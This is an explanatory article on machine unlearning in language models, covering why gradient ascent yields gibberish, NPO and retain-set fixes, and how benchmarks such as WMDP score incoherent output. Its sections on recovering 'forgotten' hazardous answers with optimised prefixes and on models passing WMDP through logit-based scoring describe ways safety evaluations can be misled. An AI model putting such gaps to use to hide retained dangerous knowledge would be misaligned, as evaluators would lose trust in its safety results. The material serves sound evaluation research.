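# Whether incoherent output on forgotten content counts as successful unlearning in language models

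## What is unlearning, and why does gradient ascent produce gibberish?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data, knowledge or behaviour. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, programs that assign images or records to a fixed set of categories. Large language models have made the problem more pressing and much harder. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous body of text, and they memorise some of that text in the process. Anyone who asks the right question can then retrieve it.

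*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) motivates unlearning with the risks that a model may reveal private details such as social security numbers, reproduce passages from copyrighted books, or help someone overcome an obstacle to building a biological weapon. It notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act both give people a right to have their data deleted. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) adds that a model may have learned false facts, a user may withdraw consent, or a company's content rules may change faster than the company can train new models.

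The clean way to make a model forget unwanted training examples would be to remove them and retrain from scratch. That is far too expensive for a large language model, so developers train the finished model briefly on a new objective, hoping to get roughly the model that retraining would have produced.

The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* contains examples on which the model should behave as before. A *retrained model* is trained from scratch without the forget set and serves as the reference for perfect unlearning. A *forget prompt* is a question or text opening meant to elicit forgotten content. *Utility* is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget.

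Retraining a full-sized commercial system is too expensive for anyone to do, so researchers build small test cases where they can afford it. The best known is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which consists of 200 invented authors with twenty questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, no model can have read about them beforehand. An experimenter can train one copy of a model on all 200 authors and another on only 180, and the second copy is then the retrained model for the missing twenty.

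### Five possible outputs

Suppose the 200 included Maren Tolvik, a novelist born in Bergen, and a developer has tried to make the model forget her. Someone asks the model where she was born, then asks an unrelated question as a check.

| Kind of output | "Where was Maren Tolvik born?" | "What is the capital of France?" |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Maren Tolvik was born in Bergen. | Paris. |
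| Fluent wrong answer | Maren Tolvik was born in Lisbon. | Paris. |
| Refusal | I don't know where she was born. | Paris. |
| Gibberish on this question only | always always always always | Paris. |
| Gibberish on every question | always always always always | always always always always |

Gibberish, or incoherent output, is text that does not work as language, such as one token repeated over and over, random characters, or broken strings of words. A fluent wrong answer is not gibberish. The behavior in the last row is called *collapse*. A collapsed model and a model whose gibberish is confined to the forget prompt can give exactly the same reply to that prompt, and only the check question distinguishes them. Much of the disagreement over gibberish concerns the fourth row, as hardly anyone defends collapse.

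The repeated "always" is a real output from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper applied gradient ascent, explained below, to a small Llama model, with a tenth of TOFU as the forget set. When asked for the professions of one fictitious author's parents, the original model answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. The unlearned model repeated "always". Yao and colleagues used a forget set of harmful questions and answers on OPT-1.3B and got replies containing only blank space. They also report a run, which they label a failure, in which the model gave broken output even on a harmless question. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, a trick question, it repeated "### Answer:".

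Which rows count as success depends on the standard. Under the *suppression standard*, unlearning succeeds if the unwanted content no longer appears, so a model can pass by producing gibberish. Under the *retrained-model standard*, it succeeds if nobody could tell the model apart from the retrained one. The retrained model has learned to answer questions about 180 other authors in full sentences, so it will most likely make up a birthplace for Maren Tolvik, and the second row comes closest to that. Zhang and colleagues describe the target similarly, as the same sentence templates with the wrong names.

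### A loss with no floor

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this backwards on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, the GA loss is

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. The reasoning behind it is simple. Training on the forget set pushed these probabilities up, so pushing them down should undo the training and leave something like the retrained model.

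The undoing is approximate at best. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, objects that the training of a large network depends on the path it took, so gradient ascent on one part of the data at the end does not reverse the earlier updates. A more basic problem is that the loss is the logarithm of a probability, so it cannot exceed 0 but has no lower limit. At a probability of one half the loss is about −0.7, at one in a thousand it is −6.9, at 10^−10 it is −23, and at 10^−100 it is −230. By any human measure the model had forgotten the answer long before the last of these, yet each further tenfold drop in probability still improves the loss by the same amount, and no value of the loss marks unlearning as complete.

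A high loss also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour has gone. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the prediction loss on the harmful examples had climbed past 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still answered harmful questions with harmful text. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it was printing blanks. The loss measures only the listed answers, and a model can become very unlikely to produce those while still being able to produce many other harmful ones. A developer who watches the outputs will therefore keep training well after the loss looks high enough.

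What happens during that extra training follows from the *softmax*, the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. If z is the logit of the correct token and z_j the logit of any token j, then the correct token's probability is

p = e^z / (sum of e^(z_j) over the whole vocabulary).

Taking logarithms gives log p = z − log(sum), and differentiating with respect to z gives

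gradient on the correct token's logit = 1 − p.

Gradient ascent lowers z in proportion to 1 − p. When the model still gives the answer a high probability, p = 0.99, the push is only 0.01. It rises to 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.99 at p = 0.01, and 0.999999 when p is one in a million. The push on an example the model has already forgotten is therefore close to its maximum, and it continues for as long as training runs. Ordinary training uses the same expression to raise z, so the push fades as p approaches 1 and examples the model has already learned cause little further change. Gradient ascent starts near p = 1 and moves p toward 0, where the push does not fade.

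Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a toy classifier whose logits are the input x multiplied by a table of weights. Once the classifier gives almost no probability to an example's label, the gradient on that label's weights is almost exactly x. Each step then moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, so the distance they travel is proportional to the number of steps.

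The toy example also suggests how damage spreads from one question to another. If a step subtracts a multiple of x from a label's weights, the label's score on a different input also falls, by an amount that depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Prompts in a language model overlap heavily because the same parameters process all of them, and the forget answers consist largely of ordinary words. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, criticize these methods for suppressing every word of an answer alike. In "Maren Tolvik was born in Bergen", only the last word needs to be forgotten, but the loss also includes "was", "born" and "in". At first the push on these words is small, because the model predicts them with near certainty and 1 − p is close to zero. Once updates aimed at other words have lowered their probabilities a little, the push grows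 and lowers them further.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that plain gradient ascent has no stationary point, meaning no parameter setting at which training would settle. In their runs on TOFU, the model's loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, utility fell to zero, and the output degenerated into noise. They left the method out of their comparison of fourteen others, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". Other researchers do use it, but rely on stopping early. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's resemblance to the retrained model improved briefly, then declined. When 1% of TOFU was to be forgotten, the resemblance peaked at the sixth gradient step. The best stopping point varied from case to case, and they found no pattern in it.

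### Where the freed probability goes

An endless push explains why the model breaks. It does not yet explain why the model writes "always" rather than "Lisbon".

Probabilities over the vocabulary add up to 1, so when one token loses probability, others must gain it. The GA loss depends only on the probability of the unwanted answer, so a model can lower it equally well by shifting that probability to another city, a polite refusal or a punctuation mark. Yao and colleagues accept this as a drawback of training only on bad examples, which give no information about what a good reply would look like. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) say that for methods of this type the output on the forget set is "not well-defined", and they attribute the random tokens to this. Zhou and colleagues also criticise the whole family of methods because p is a ratio, so it falls if the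 correct token's logit goes down or if other logits go up.

Among the other tokens, however, gradient ascent increases the lead of those that are already more likely. The derivative of log p with respect to the logit of another token j is −p_j, so each step raises that logit in proportion to the token's current probability.

Imagine a model with a four-token vocabulary that completes "Maren Tolvik was born in" with Bergen at probability 0.90, Oslo at 0.08, Lisbon at 0.015 and "always" at 0.005. If Bergen's logit alone fell until its probability was negligible, the other three would keep their relative proportions, with Oslo at 0.80, Lisbon at 0.15 and "always" at 0.05. If gradient ascent then took one more step of size 1, Oslo's logit would rise by 0.80, Lisbon's by 0.15 and that of "always" by 0.05, bringing their probabilities to about 0.89, 0.09 and 0.03. Because Bergen's probability was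 already negligible, the main effect of this step would be to move probability from Lisbon and "always" to Oslo, the most likely remaining token.

This is the *squeezing effect*. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a step of gradient ascent is guaranteed to raise the probability of the output that was already most likely. That output tends to gain more, at the expense of all the others, when the suppressed output was less likely to begin with. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) applies this to preference training, a related technique that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Pushing down a bad answer does little harm while the answer is still likely, but continuing after it has become very unlikely is harmful.

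In the four-token example, the squeeze ends in a fluent wrong answer, Oslo. Something similar happens early in real runs, but the result is often worse because the most likely alternative to a memorised sentence tends to be the same fact in other words. To test this, Li and colleagues sampled many replies to each forget prompt from the original model, sorted them into high, middle and low probability bands, and tracked each band's probability during unlearning. The high band held the replies closest in meaning to the forbidden answer. Under gradient ascent, its probability rose at first, then fell as further updates wrecked the model.

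The model probably ends up repeating "always" because the forget examples all update shared parameters. Each example lowers the probability of its own tokens, and together they lower the probability of names, places and most common small words. A token that rarely occurs in the forget answers avoids this, and it gains a little probability from every update that raises the tokens not being suppressed. If it ever becomes the most likely token at most positions, whatever the context, the squeezing effect locks it in, and a model that picks the most likely token at every step will repeat it endlessly. This explanation remains a reconstruction, because no one in this literature seems to have traced the whole sequence in a real model.

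In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked at the first token that unlearned models predict. They found that methods in the gradient-ascent family give sharply peaked predictions, with very high scores on a few rare or irrelevant tokens. "Random" is therefore a slightly inaccurate word for this kind of gibberish, because a model that had merely lost the answer would spread its probability across many tokens, while these models put nearly all of it on a few arbitrary ones.

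### Negative preference optimization

If the trouble lies in pushing on examples that are already forgotten, an obvious repair is to make the push fade. Zhang and colleagues built *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to do that. They took it from a method of preference training that learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected half. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

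L_NPO = (2/b) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^b),

where b is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r shrinks to zero the loss shrinks to zero too, and it can go no lower. Its gradient is the gradient of the GA loss multiplied, example by example, by a weight

W = 2r^b / (r^b + 1).

At the start, r = 1 and W = 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. With b = 0.1, the weight W then falls as follows.

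| r, current probability over original | W |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| e^−10 (about 1 in 22,000) | 0.54 |
| e^−20 | 0.24 |
| e^−50 | 0.013 |
| e^−100 | 0.00009 |

The ratio r is measured over the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 25-token answer reaches an r of e^−50 when each token keeps about 14% of its former probability. A large enough drop in a single token's probability has the same effect. Yin and colleagues note that this is useful because one weight covers the entire answer, so strongly suppressing "Bergen" also reduces the pressure to suppress "was born in". The smaller b is, the longer the weight stays near 1, and in the limit as b approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

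Zhang and colleagues back the design with a theorem about speed. Its setting is logistic regression, in which a model with a vector of parameters θ sorts inputs into two classes and gives the first class the probability sigmoid(⟨x, θ⟩). The forget set has n examples, no more than there are parameters. Their inputs are linearly independent, of bounded length, and nearly at right angles to one another: no two may have an inner product larger than a constant divided by n. Training is plain gradient descent on one loss or the other, with step size η (at most 1 in the case of NPO). After t steps, the distance between the current parameters and the initial ones satisfies

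- for GA: between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n, so it grows linearly with t;
- for NPO: between C₁√n·log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁√n·log(C₃ηt/n + 1), so it grows with the logarithm of t.

The constants differ between the two lines. They depend on the bounds in the assumptions and, for NPO, also on b. If we ignore the constants to get a rough comparison, GA has moved 1,000 units after 1,000 steps, and NPO has moved about seven.

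Both methods diverge, but NPO does so exponentially more slowly. NPO still diverges because its loss reaches its lower bound of zero only when r is exactly zero, which no finite logits can achieve. The theorem measures distance weighted by the forget inputs, which amounts to how far the model's scores on the forget examples have moved. It doesn't cover other prompts or language, so the evidence for those comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared each unlearned model with a retrained one on an artificial two-class task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. On the examples to keep, the GA models drifted away without limit, while NPO with a retain term drifted slowly and then settled. On TOFU, NPO also stayed much closer to the original model than GA did and wrote far more readable answers.

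A later proposal, *BLADE* (2026), trains the model towards uncertainty on the forget set and switches the gradient off completely once the uncertainty reaches a set share of its maximum. This goes further than NPO, whose weight approaches zero but never reaches it.

NPO can still produce gibberish. Gu and colleagues show an NPO-trained model answering a question about a withdrawn painkiller with a string of repeated odd tokens, and Zhou and colleagues saw the utility score on one TOFU task drop from 0.76 to 0.11. The fading weight limits how long the push lasts but doesn't control where the freed probability goes, and by the time the weight has faded, the shared parameters may already have moved too far. Zhou and colleagues also had ChatGPT mark which words in each forget answer carried the private information, and applied NPO to those words alone. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model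 got worse at predicting the ordinary words, even though the loss excluded them.

When an NPO-trained model does stay fluent, it is often still in the early phase of the squeeze. Li and colleagues asked one such model which language another of the fictitious authors writes in. The memorised answer ended "in English to reach a global audience". The new answer, "She mainly writes in English," gave the same fact in different words.

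### What a retain-set term can and cannot do

The other common repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Combined with gradient ascent this gives *GradDiff*, whose loss is

L_GradDiff = L_GA + λ × (average over the retain set of −log π(y | x)),

with λ setting the balance. The new term punishes the model for becoming worse at text it should still handle. When it works, it turns collapse into gibberish on forget prompts only, the fifth row of the table into the fourth.

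Adding a retain term does not give the loss a lower bound. The retain term can't fall below zero, but the GA term can fall without limit, so their sum can too, whatever the value of λ. When the model predicts the retain set well, the retain term's gradient is almost zero, while an already forgotten example still produces a gradient of nearly full strength. The retain term therefore starts to counteract the GA term only after predictions on the retain set have begun to get worse. Li and colleagues report from earlier work that the GA term tends to dominate the updates, and Singh and colleagues found that models produced gibberish even with a retain term.

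The term's benefit varies widely. Zhou and colleagues ran both methods with and without it on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. The scores below measure how well the model still answers questions about material it should have kept.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6 | 69.4 |
| GA alone | 0 | 0 |
| GA with retain term | 5.9 | 3.7 |
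| NPO alone | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain term | 42.4 | 10.6 |

The retain term preserved almost none of the model's utility when added to gradient ascent. When added to NPO, it preserved most of the utility on news and rather little on books. GradDiff did better on TOFU, where Yin and colleagues found that it usually settled at a point where the retain term balanced the gradient ascent. They acknowledge that they assume this balance for GradDiff and do not derive it. The balance failed in the largest of their three models, which has eight billion parameters. GradDiff drove the forgotten answers below the level of the retrained model, and the model's ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts also collapsed.

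The retain term contains no replies to the forget prompts, so it affects those replies only indirectly. It can still shape them if the retain and forget sets are similar, as they are in TOFU. Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain ones. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 alongside NPO improved utility and also brought the model's behaviour on the *forget* set closer to that of the retrained model. They conjecture that the retain examples preserve the sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, which would explain answers such as "Maren Tolvik was born in Lisbon." At a weight of 5, part of the gain on the forget set was lost, possibly because the retain term was overpowering the forgetting. If the conjecture is right, the benefit depends on having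 retain examples that resemble the forget set. General encyclopedia text would do much less to teach the model how to answer a question about a novelist it is supposed never to have heard of.

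## Why have some researchers accepted gibberish as success?

A model can learn from retain examples how to phrase an answer about an unfamiliar novelist, but neither these examples nor a forget set of harmful answers shows it how to reply to someone who asks for the most efficient way to kill people. Yao and colleagues started from this gap in 2023, and their paper is an early and unusually explicit statement of the view that it is acceptable for a model to answer such requests with nonsense.

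### Training on bad examples alone

The usual way to make a model safe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people write good answers and rank the model's own. Good answers are expensive to collect, but developers can gather bad ones at little cost because users report them and testers can provoke them automatically. Yao and colleagues asked what a developer could achieve with only the bad answers.

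The first of their two premises is that bad examples don't show the developer what good output looks like, and no outside model is available to show it.

The second premise is that a harmful answer is much worse than a useless one. A user who gets hundreds of good replies and one terrible one may stop trusting the product at once. A developer with little money should therefore stop the bad output first and work on good output later. If both premises hold, nonsense is the expected result, and Yao and colleagues say repeatedly that they expected it.

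They also deliberately set aside the retrained model as a standard, because their forget examples stand for a general concept, such as harmfulness, and need not come from the model's training data. If a developer's list of harmful questions and answers was never in that data, retraining without the list would reproduce the original harmful model.

They tolerated gibberish only on forget prompts. On ordinary prompts they required the output to stay as close as possible to the original model's, and they added a loss term that penalises any difference between the two models' predictions on ordinary questions. The method their tables label "GA" includes this term, so it is closer to GradDiff than to plain gradient ascent. They also found that the ordinary text had to have the same format as the forget set. If one was questions and answers and the other was book text, the model could learn to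 choose its behaviour based on format alone.

### Harmful answers, a novel and false facts

At first, the choice between the suppression standard and the retrained-model standard did not depend on whether researchers worked on safety or on privacy and copyright. Yao and colleagues applied the same reasoning to three kinds of content, and they said explicitly that the output for copyrighted text could be unreadable strings.

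For harmful content, they used a public collection of dangerous questions and answers and judged the replies with an automatic moderation model. For copyright, they first trained each model further on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make sure it had learned the book. They then gave it a passage of about 200 characters, had it generate the next 200, and counted the continuation as a leak if it shared enough wording with the real text. For false facts, the forget set contained wrong answers to misleading questions, and they counted a reply as wrong if it was clearly more similar to the known false answer than to the correct one.

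These are the results for Llama 2 7B, the largest of their three models.

| | Harmful questions | Harry Potter passages | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted output before | 54% | 81% | 49.5% |
| Unwanted output after | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| Same, on similar prompts outside the forget set | 1% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Diversity before | 0.355 | 0.667 | 0.435 |
| Diversity after | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
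| Fluency after | 1.288 | not meaningful | not meaningful |

Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output, so 0.007 means seven distinct tokens per thousand. Fluency measures how predictable the text is to the original model, and a lower score is better. A single character repeated many times is very predictable, so the researchers marked fluency "not meaningful" wherever one repeated character made up more than 80% of the output. When prompted with the novel, Llama 2 printed only blank space. A smaller model, OPT-1.3B, wrote "Harry" over and over.

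The apparent exception, a diversity of 0.953 on harmful questions, is probably an artifact of word counting. The sample replies repeat the fragment "textt" without spaces, and a program that splits text at spaces would count such a string as one word that never recurs. Yao and colleagues had intended high diversity to indicate informative and helpful replies.

Results on normal prompts were mostly good. A separate model scored the quality of the replies, and on ordinary book text the score barely changed, from −4.657 to −4.664. On ordinary questions, after the removal of harmful content, it fell from −3.338 to −4.252. The researchers call these scores similar, but the drop is somewhat larger than the 0.6-point gain they attributed to chance in another run, so the model may have become slightly worse.

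They also compared the method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B. Gradient ascent reduced harmful replies to 1%, compared with 4% for full RLHF, and took about 2% of RLHF's computing time. But the gradient-ascent model's replies scored 0.118 for diversity, compared with 0.868 for the RLHF model's. Gradient ascent is therefore preferable if researchers count only harmful replies, though people who have to read the replies would probably prefer RLHF.

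Yao and colleagues preferred nonsense to a fluent wrong answer. When a rival method taught a model to reply that Harry Potter was an actor, a writer or a director, they objected that giving no answer is better than giving an incorrect one. Under the retrained-model standard, however, a fluent mistake like this is often the best available result.

Later researchers adopted the same preference. In *BLADE*'s tests, the unlearned model sometimes printed tokens that formed no language. *BLADE* defends this for private, copyrighted and hazardous content, arguing that a plausible wrong answer may mislead people, while an obviously empty one signals that the knowledge is absent. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), another unlearning method, produced blank replies to harmful prompts and counted them as complete unlearning with a slight loss of fluency. On TOFU, the retrained model often gave information related to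 the forgotten authors, so *OBLIVIATE* declined to treat that model as a strict gold standard and rated its own blank replies above the retrained model's answers.

### The argument from misuse

The suppression standard is most persuasive for weapons knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that approximates the knowledge a person would need for a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The paper also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction.

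These researchers point out that a model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, and that attackers keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round the refusal. A model without the knowledge can't reveal it, however the prompt is worded. On this view, an output should be judged only by whether it helps the attacker, and a page of repeated words doesn't help someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

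A defender of the suppression standard can also argue that gibberish contains nothing useful, whereas a fluent wrong answer about a pathogen may still contain correct fragments that an expert might pick out, because the model knows a lot of related biology. When an automated attack on the unlearned model produced only gibberish, Li, Pan and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of resilience.

There is also no obvious retrained model to imitate. The forget set for biology was a collection of research papers, which the researchers used as a sample of a much larger body of hazardous knowledge. They wanted to remove all of that knowledge, including what the model had learned from other sources. A model retrained without those papers would meet the retrained-model standard perfectly, but it could have learned much of the same material elsewhere and might still answer a dangerous question fluently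 and correctly.

Critics of the suppression standard accept part of this. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should apply only to methods that aim to match a retrained model. Yet they agree that a retrained model may repeat deleted information if the remaining data also contain it, and that withholding an answer is often enough when the goal is only to control output. They object to the name and the guarantee it implies. They class gradient ascent as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation, and want researchers to test each against its own stated aim.

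They add a case in which suppressing the original answers would not be enough. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model could print nonsense whenever someone asks one of the original questions and still keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Their owner would have little reason to be satisfied. The misuse argument does not address this problem, because it concerns only what an attacker can extract and not what a developer may keep.

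### Other people ask the same questions

The argument so far is only about attackers. Most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors or researchers, and gibberish is useless to them too.

The trade-off can be written down roughly. Suppose a fraction p of the people asking about a subject are malicious, a useful answer to one of them does harm H on average, and a useful answer to anyone else does an amount of good B. Withholding answers on the whole subject is then worthwhile if

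pH > (1 − p)B.

If one person in 100,000 is malicious, H has to be about 100,000 times as large as B. That is easy to believe for help with starting a pandemic, but much harder to believe for another request in Yao and colleagues' harmful set, which asked for insults for someone with smelly hair. Their general claim that harmful output is far worse than useless output is therefore true of some forget sets but doubtful for others.

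The harm to legitimate users also depends on how far the damage spreads beyond the forget set, and the evidence on this is mixed. RMU lowered one seven-billion-parameter model's overall score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Scores in some subjects fell more, from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology, from 65% to 45% in computer security, and from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, where guessing would give 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes too much, including introductory material. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

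The effects of gradient ascent can spread in the same way. One test prompt in Yao and colleagues' harmful set asked how to reduce the risk of being hit by lightning, and the unlearned Llama 2 replied with the same repeated fragment it gave to questions about hurting animals. The experiment on false facts raises a similar problem on a larger scale. The researchers explain that the model only has to detect which questions resemble the misleading ones and stop answering them. But people who ask misleading questions have usually done nothing wrong, and may need a correct answer more than most people do.

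In security work, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, in its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, points out that people who know how attackers work can find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It proposes *structured access*, which gives the public the unlearned model and approved professionals the original. If the developer can check who its customers are, a virologist with an institution behind her can still get the knowledge she needs, but a student without such backing would get gibberish.

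The inequality compares answering with not answering, and a refusal, a blank page and a string of random characters are all ways of not answering. The harm from misuse is therefore a reason to withhold the information, but it doesn't show that gibberish is a good way to withhold it. That conclusion also depends on the argument's other premise, that the developer has nothing better to aim for.

### Is there really nothing better to aim for?

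Yao and colleagues' own experiments weaken this premise. In one variant, they trained OPT-1.3B to reply "I can't assist it." to every harmful question. Harmful replies stayed at 1% on the forget set and 3% on new prompts, the same rates as under gradient ascent. Diversity rose from 0.118 to 0.864, and the quality score on normal prompts improved from −3.838 to −3.257. A developer can write this refusal without hiring anyone, so a shortage of human-written answers cannot explain why a model must output nonsense.

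Another variant trained the model to answer harmful questions with unrelated replies from the ordinary data. Asked whom to steal money from, OPT-1.3B replied that nothing in the universe was as massive as the solar system. The reply is false and useless but fluent, and the researchers found that training on such replies helped the model keep its ability to write coherently.

A defender could argue that gibberish is harmless because a developer can always replace it afterwards. Yao and colleagues suggest a simple check to detect a nonsensical reply and substitute a standard one, and *BLADE* proposes the same for deployment. This is a reasonable defence of gibberish as an intermediate step, but it concedes that users should see something else. Later work includes the better reply in training. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) requires a coherent reply as part of the target,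 and *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier findings that negative examples alone can produce inconsistent or poor replies.

The claim that no retrained model exists is also weaker than it was in 2023. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for language models. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to put it back. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have filtered the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and adds its own filtered models of protein sequences. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, but they show that a laboratory can build and query a model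 without hazardous knowledge, at least at research scale.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, researchers can build a reference model for weapons knowledge, where the misuse argument is strongest. They probably can't build one for the broad harmfulness that Yao and colleagues set out to remove, so the claim that there is nothing to imitate would still hold there.

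This reason is weakest for the Harry Potter novel. Yao and colleagues trained their models on the book themselves, so they had a copy of each model from before that training. Yoon and colleagues recommend using such a copy when full retraining is too expensive. It would have been an imperfect reference, because the original training data may already have included passages from the book. Still, it could have shown how a model without this extra training would continue the novel's sentences, and it would almost certainly not have produced blank space.

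Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, briefly distinguished the two standards in 2024. They wrote that repeated words, gibberish, or answering "I don't know" even to common-sense questions "may be tolerable" for a developer who only wants to prevent undesirable content, but is unsatisfactory for one who wants to imitate the retrained model. They called imitation the stronger goal. That is usually true for a fictitious author in the TOFU benchmark, but not for weapons knowledge that a retrained model could still learn from the remaining data.

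## How do tests of hazardous knowledge score gibberish?

Researchers who remove weapons knowledge from a model rarely have a version retrained without that knowledge to compare it with, so they test the unlearned model instead, usually on WMDP. How WMDP scores gibberish depends on how a program reads the model's answers.

### Four numbers per question

WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *ICCU* (2026), which uses them to test another unlearning method, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues built the benchmark for more than $200,000. To avoid publishing a guide for attackers, they asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

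A test program gives the model a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as it does before writing any word. The program compares only the logits for A, B, C and D and records the letter with the highest one as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write any text.

Random guessing on four-option questions gives a score of 25%, so that is the target for unlearning. A much lower score would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can still distinguish it from the wrong ones.

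Li and colleagues use two other tests to check that the model has kept its general ability. MMLU has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the program reads the answers in the same way. In MT-Bench, the model writes full replies in multi-turn conversations, and another language model grades them. Only MT-Bench measures fluency, and its conversations cover general topics.

Reading logits makes sense because Li and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the model through a company's interface and can see both its text and its logits. This attacker could work out the answer from the logits even if the text were nonsense. A model that prints "always" but gives the correct letter the highest logit of the four would fail WMDP as a test of unlearning, although it would pass a test that looked only at the text.

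### A perfect score without a sentence

Suppose an unlearned model receives a question about viruses whose correct answer is B. Its logits are 2.1 for A, 1.9 for B, 2.0 for C, 1.8 for D and 15 for the token "always". A person who asked this question would get the reply "always", since A has a probability of only about 2.5 in a million. The test program ignores "always" and records the answer A.

If the model gives A the highest of the four logits on every hazardous question, it is right whenever the correct answer is A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it scores about 25%, the ideal score for unlearning, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

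A model that produces gibberish only on hazardous prompts can score as well as before on the other tests, because it still answers MMLU questions on law or history and converses normally in MT-Bench. MMLU does include virology, but there too the scoring program reads only the four answer letters. The model does not have to write a sentence about a virus at any point in the procedure.

A model that answers without regard to the question may even score closer to 25% than one that has lost exactly the dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still do well on those 20, so the paper puts the ideal score for its own test model at about 30%.

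*SHRED* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the benchmark's forget set contains the answers to its questions. It found at least one long word from the correct answer in that text for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model retrained without this text could therefore still learn many of the answers elsewhere, and would probably score above 25%.

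Scoring the answers another way would expose the problem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare three methods: taking the most likely of the four answer letters, taking the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, and scoring the text the model writes. Conclusions about unlearning change depending on the method. In one experiment, they put an optimised string of tokens before each question to bring back the forgotten answers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level when they took the most likely letter, but improved little when they scored the written text.

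In the example above, the most likely token in the whole vocabulary is "always", which is not a valid answer. A program that marked this token wrong would give the model 0% instead of 25%, and anyone looking at the result would know that something unusual had happened.

### RMU's scores

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, produces gibberish by a different route from gradient ascent. It works on the *activations*, the lists of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. Let M_new(t) be the activations at a chosen layer when the model being trained reads token t, and M_old(t) the activations of the original model at the same place. The loss is

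L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² + α × (average over the retain set of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²).

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far along it the activations should go, and α weights the retain term. The first term pulls the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same point. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Both terms are squared distances and can't fall below zero, so this loss is bounded below, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

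Li and colleagues computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. Their forget sets were biology papers and material from GitHub. They used general encyclopedia articles as the retain set because text closer to the forget set tended to reteach the model the hazardous material.

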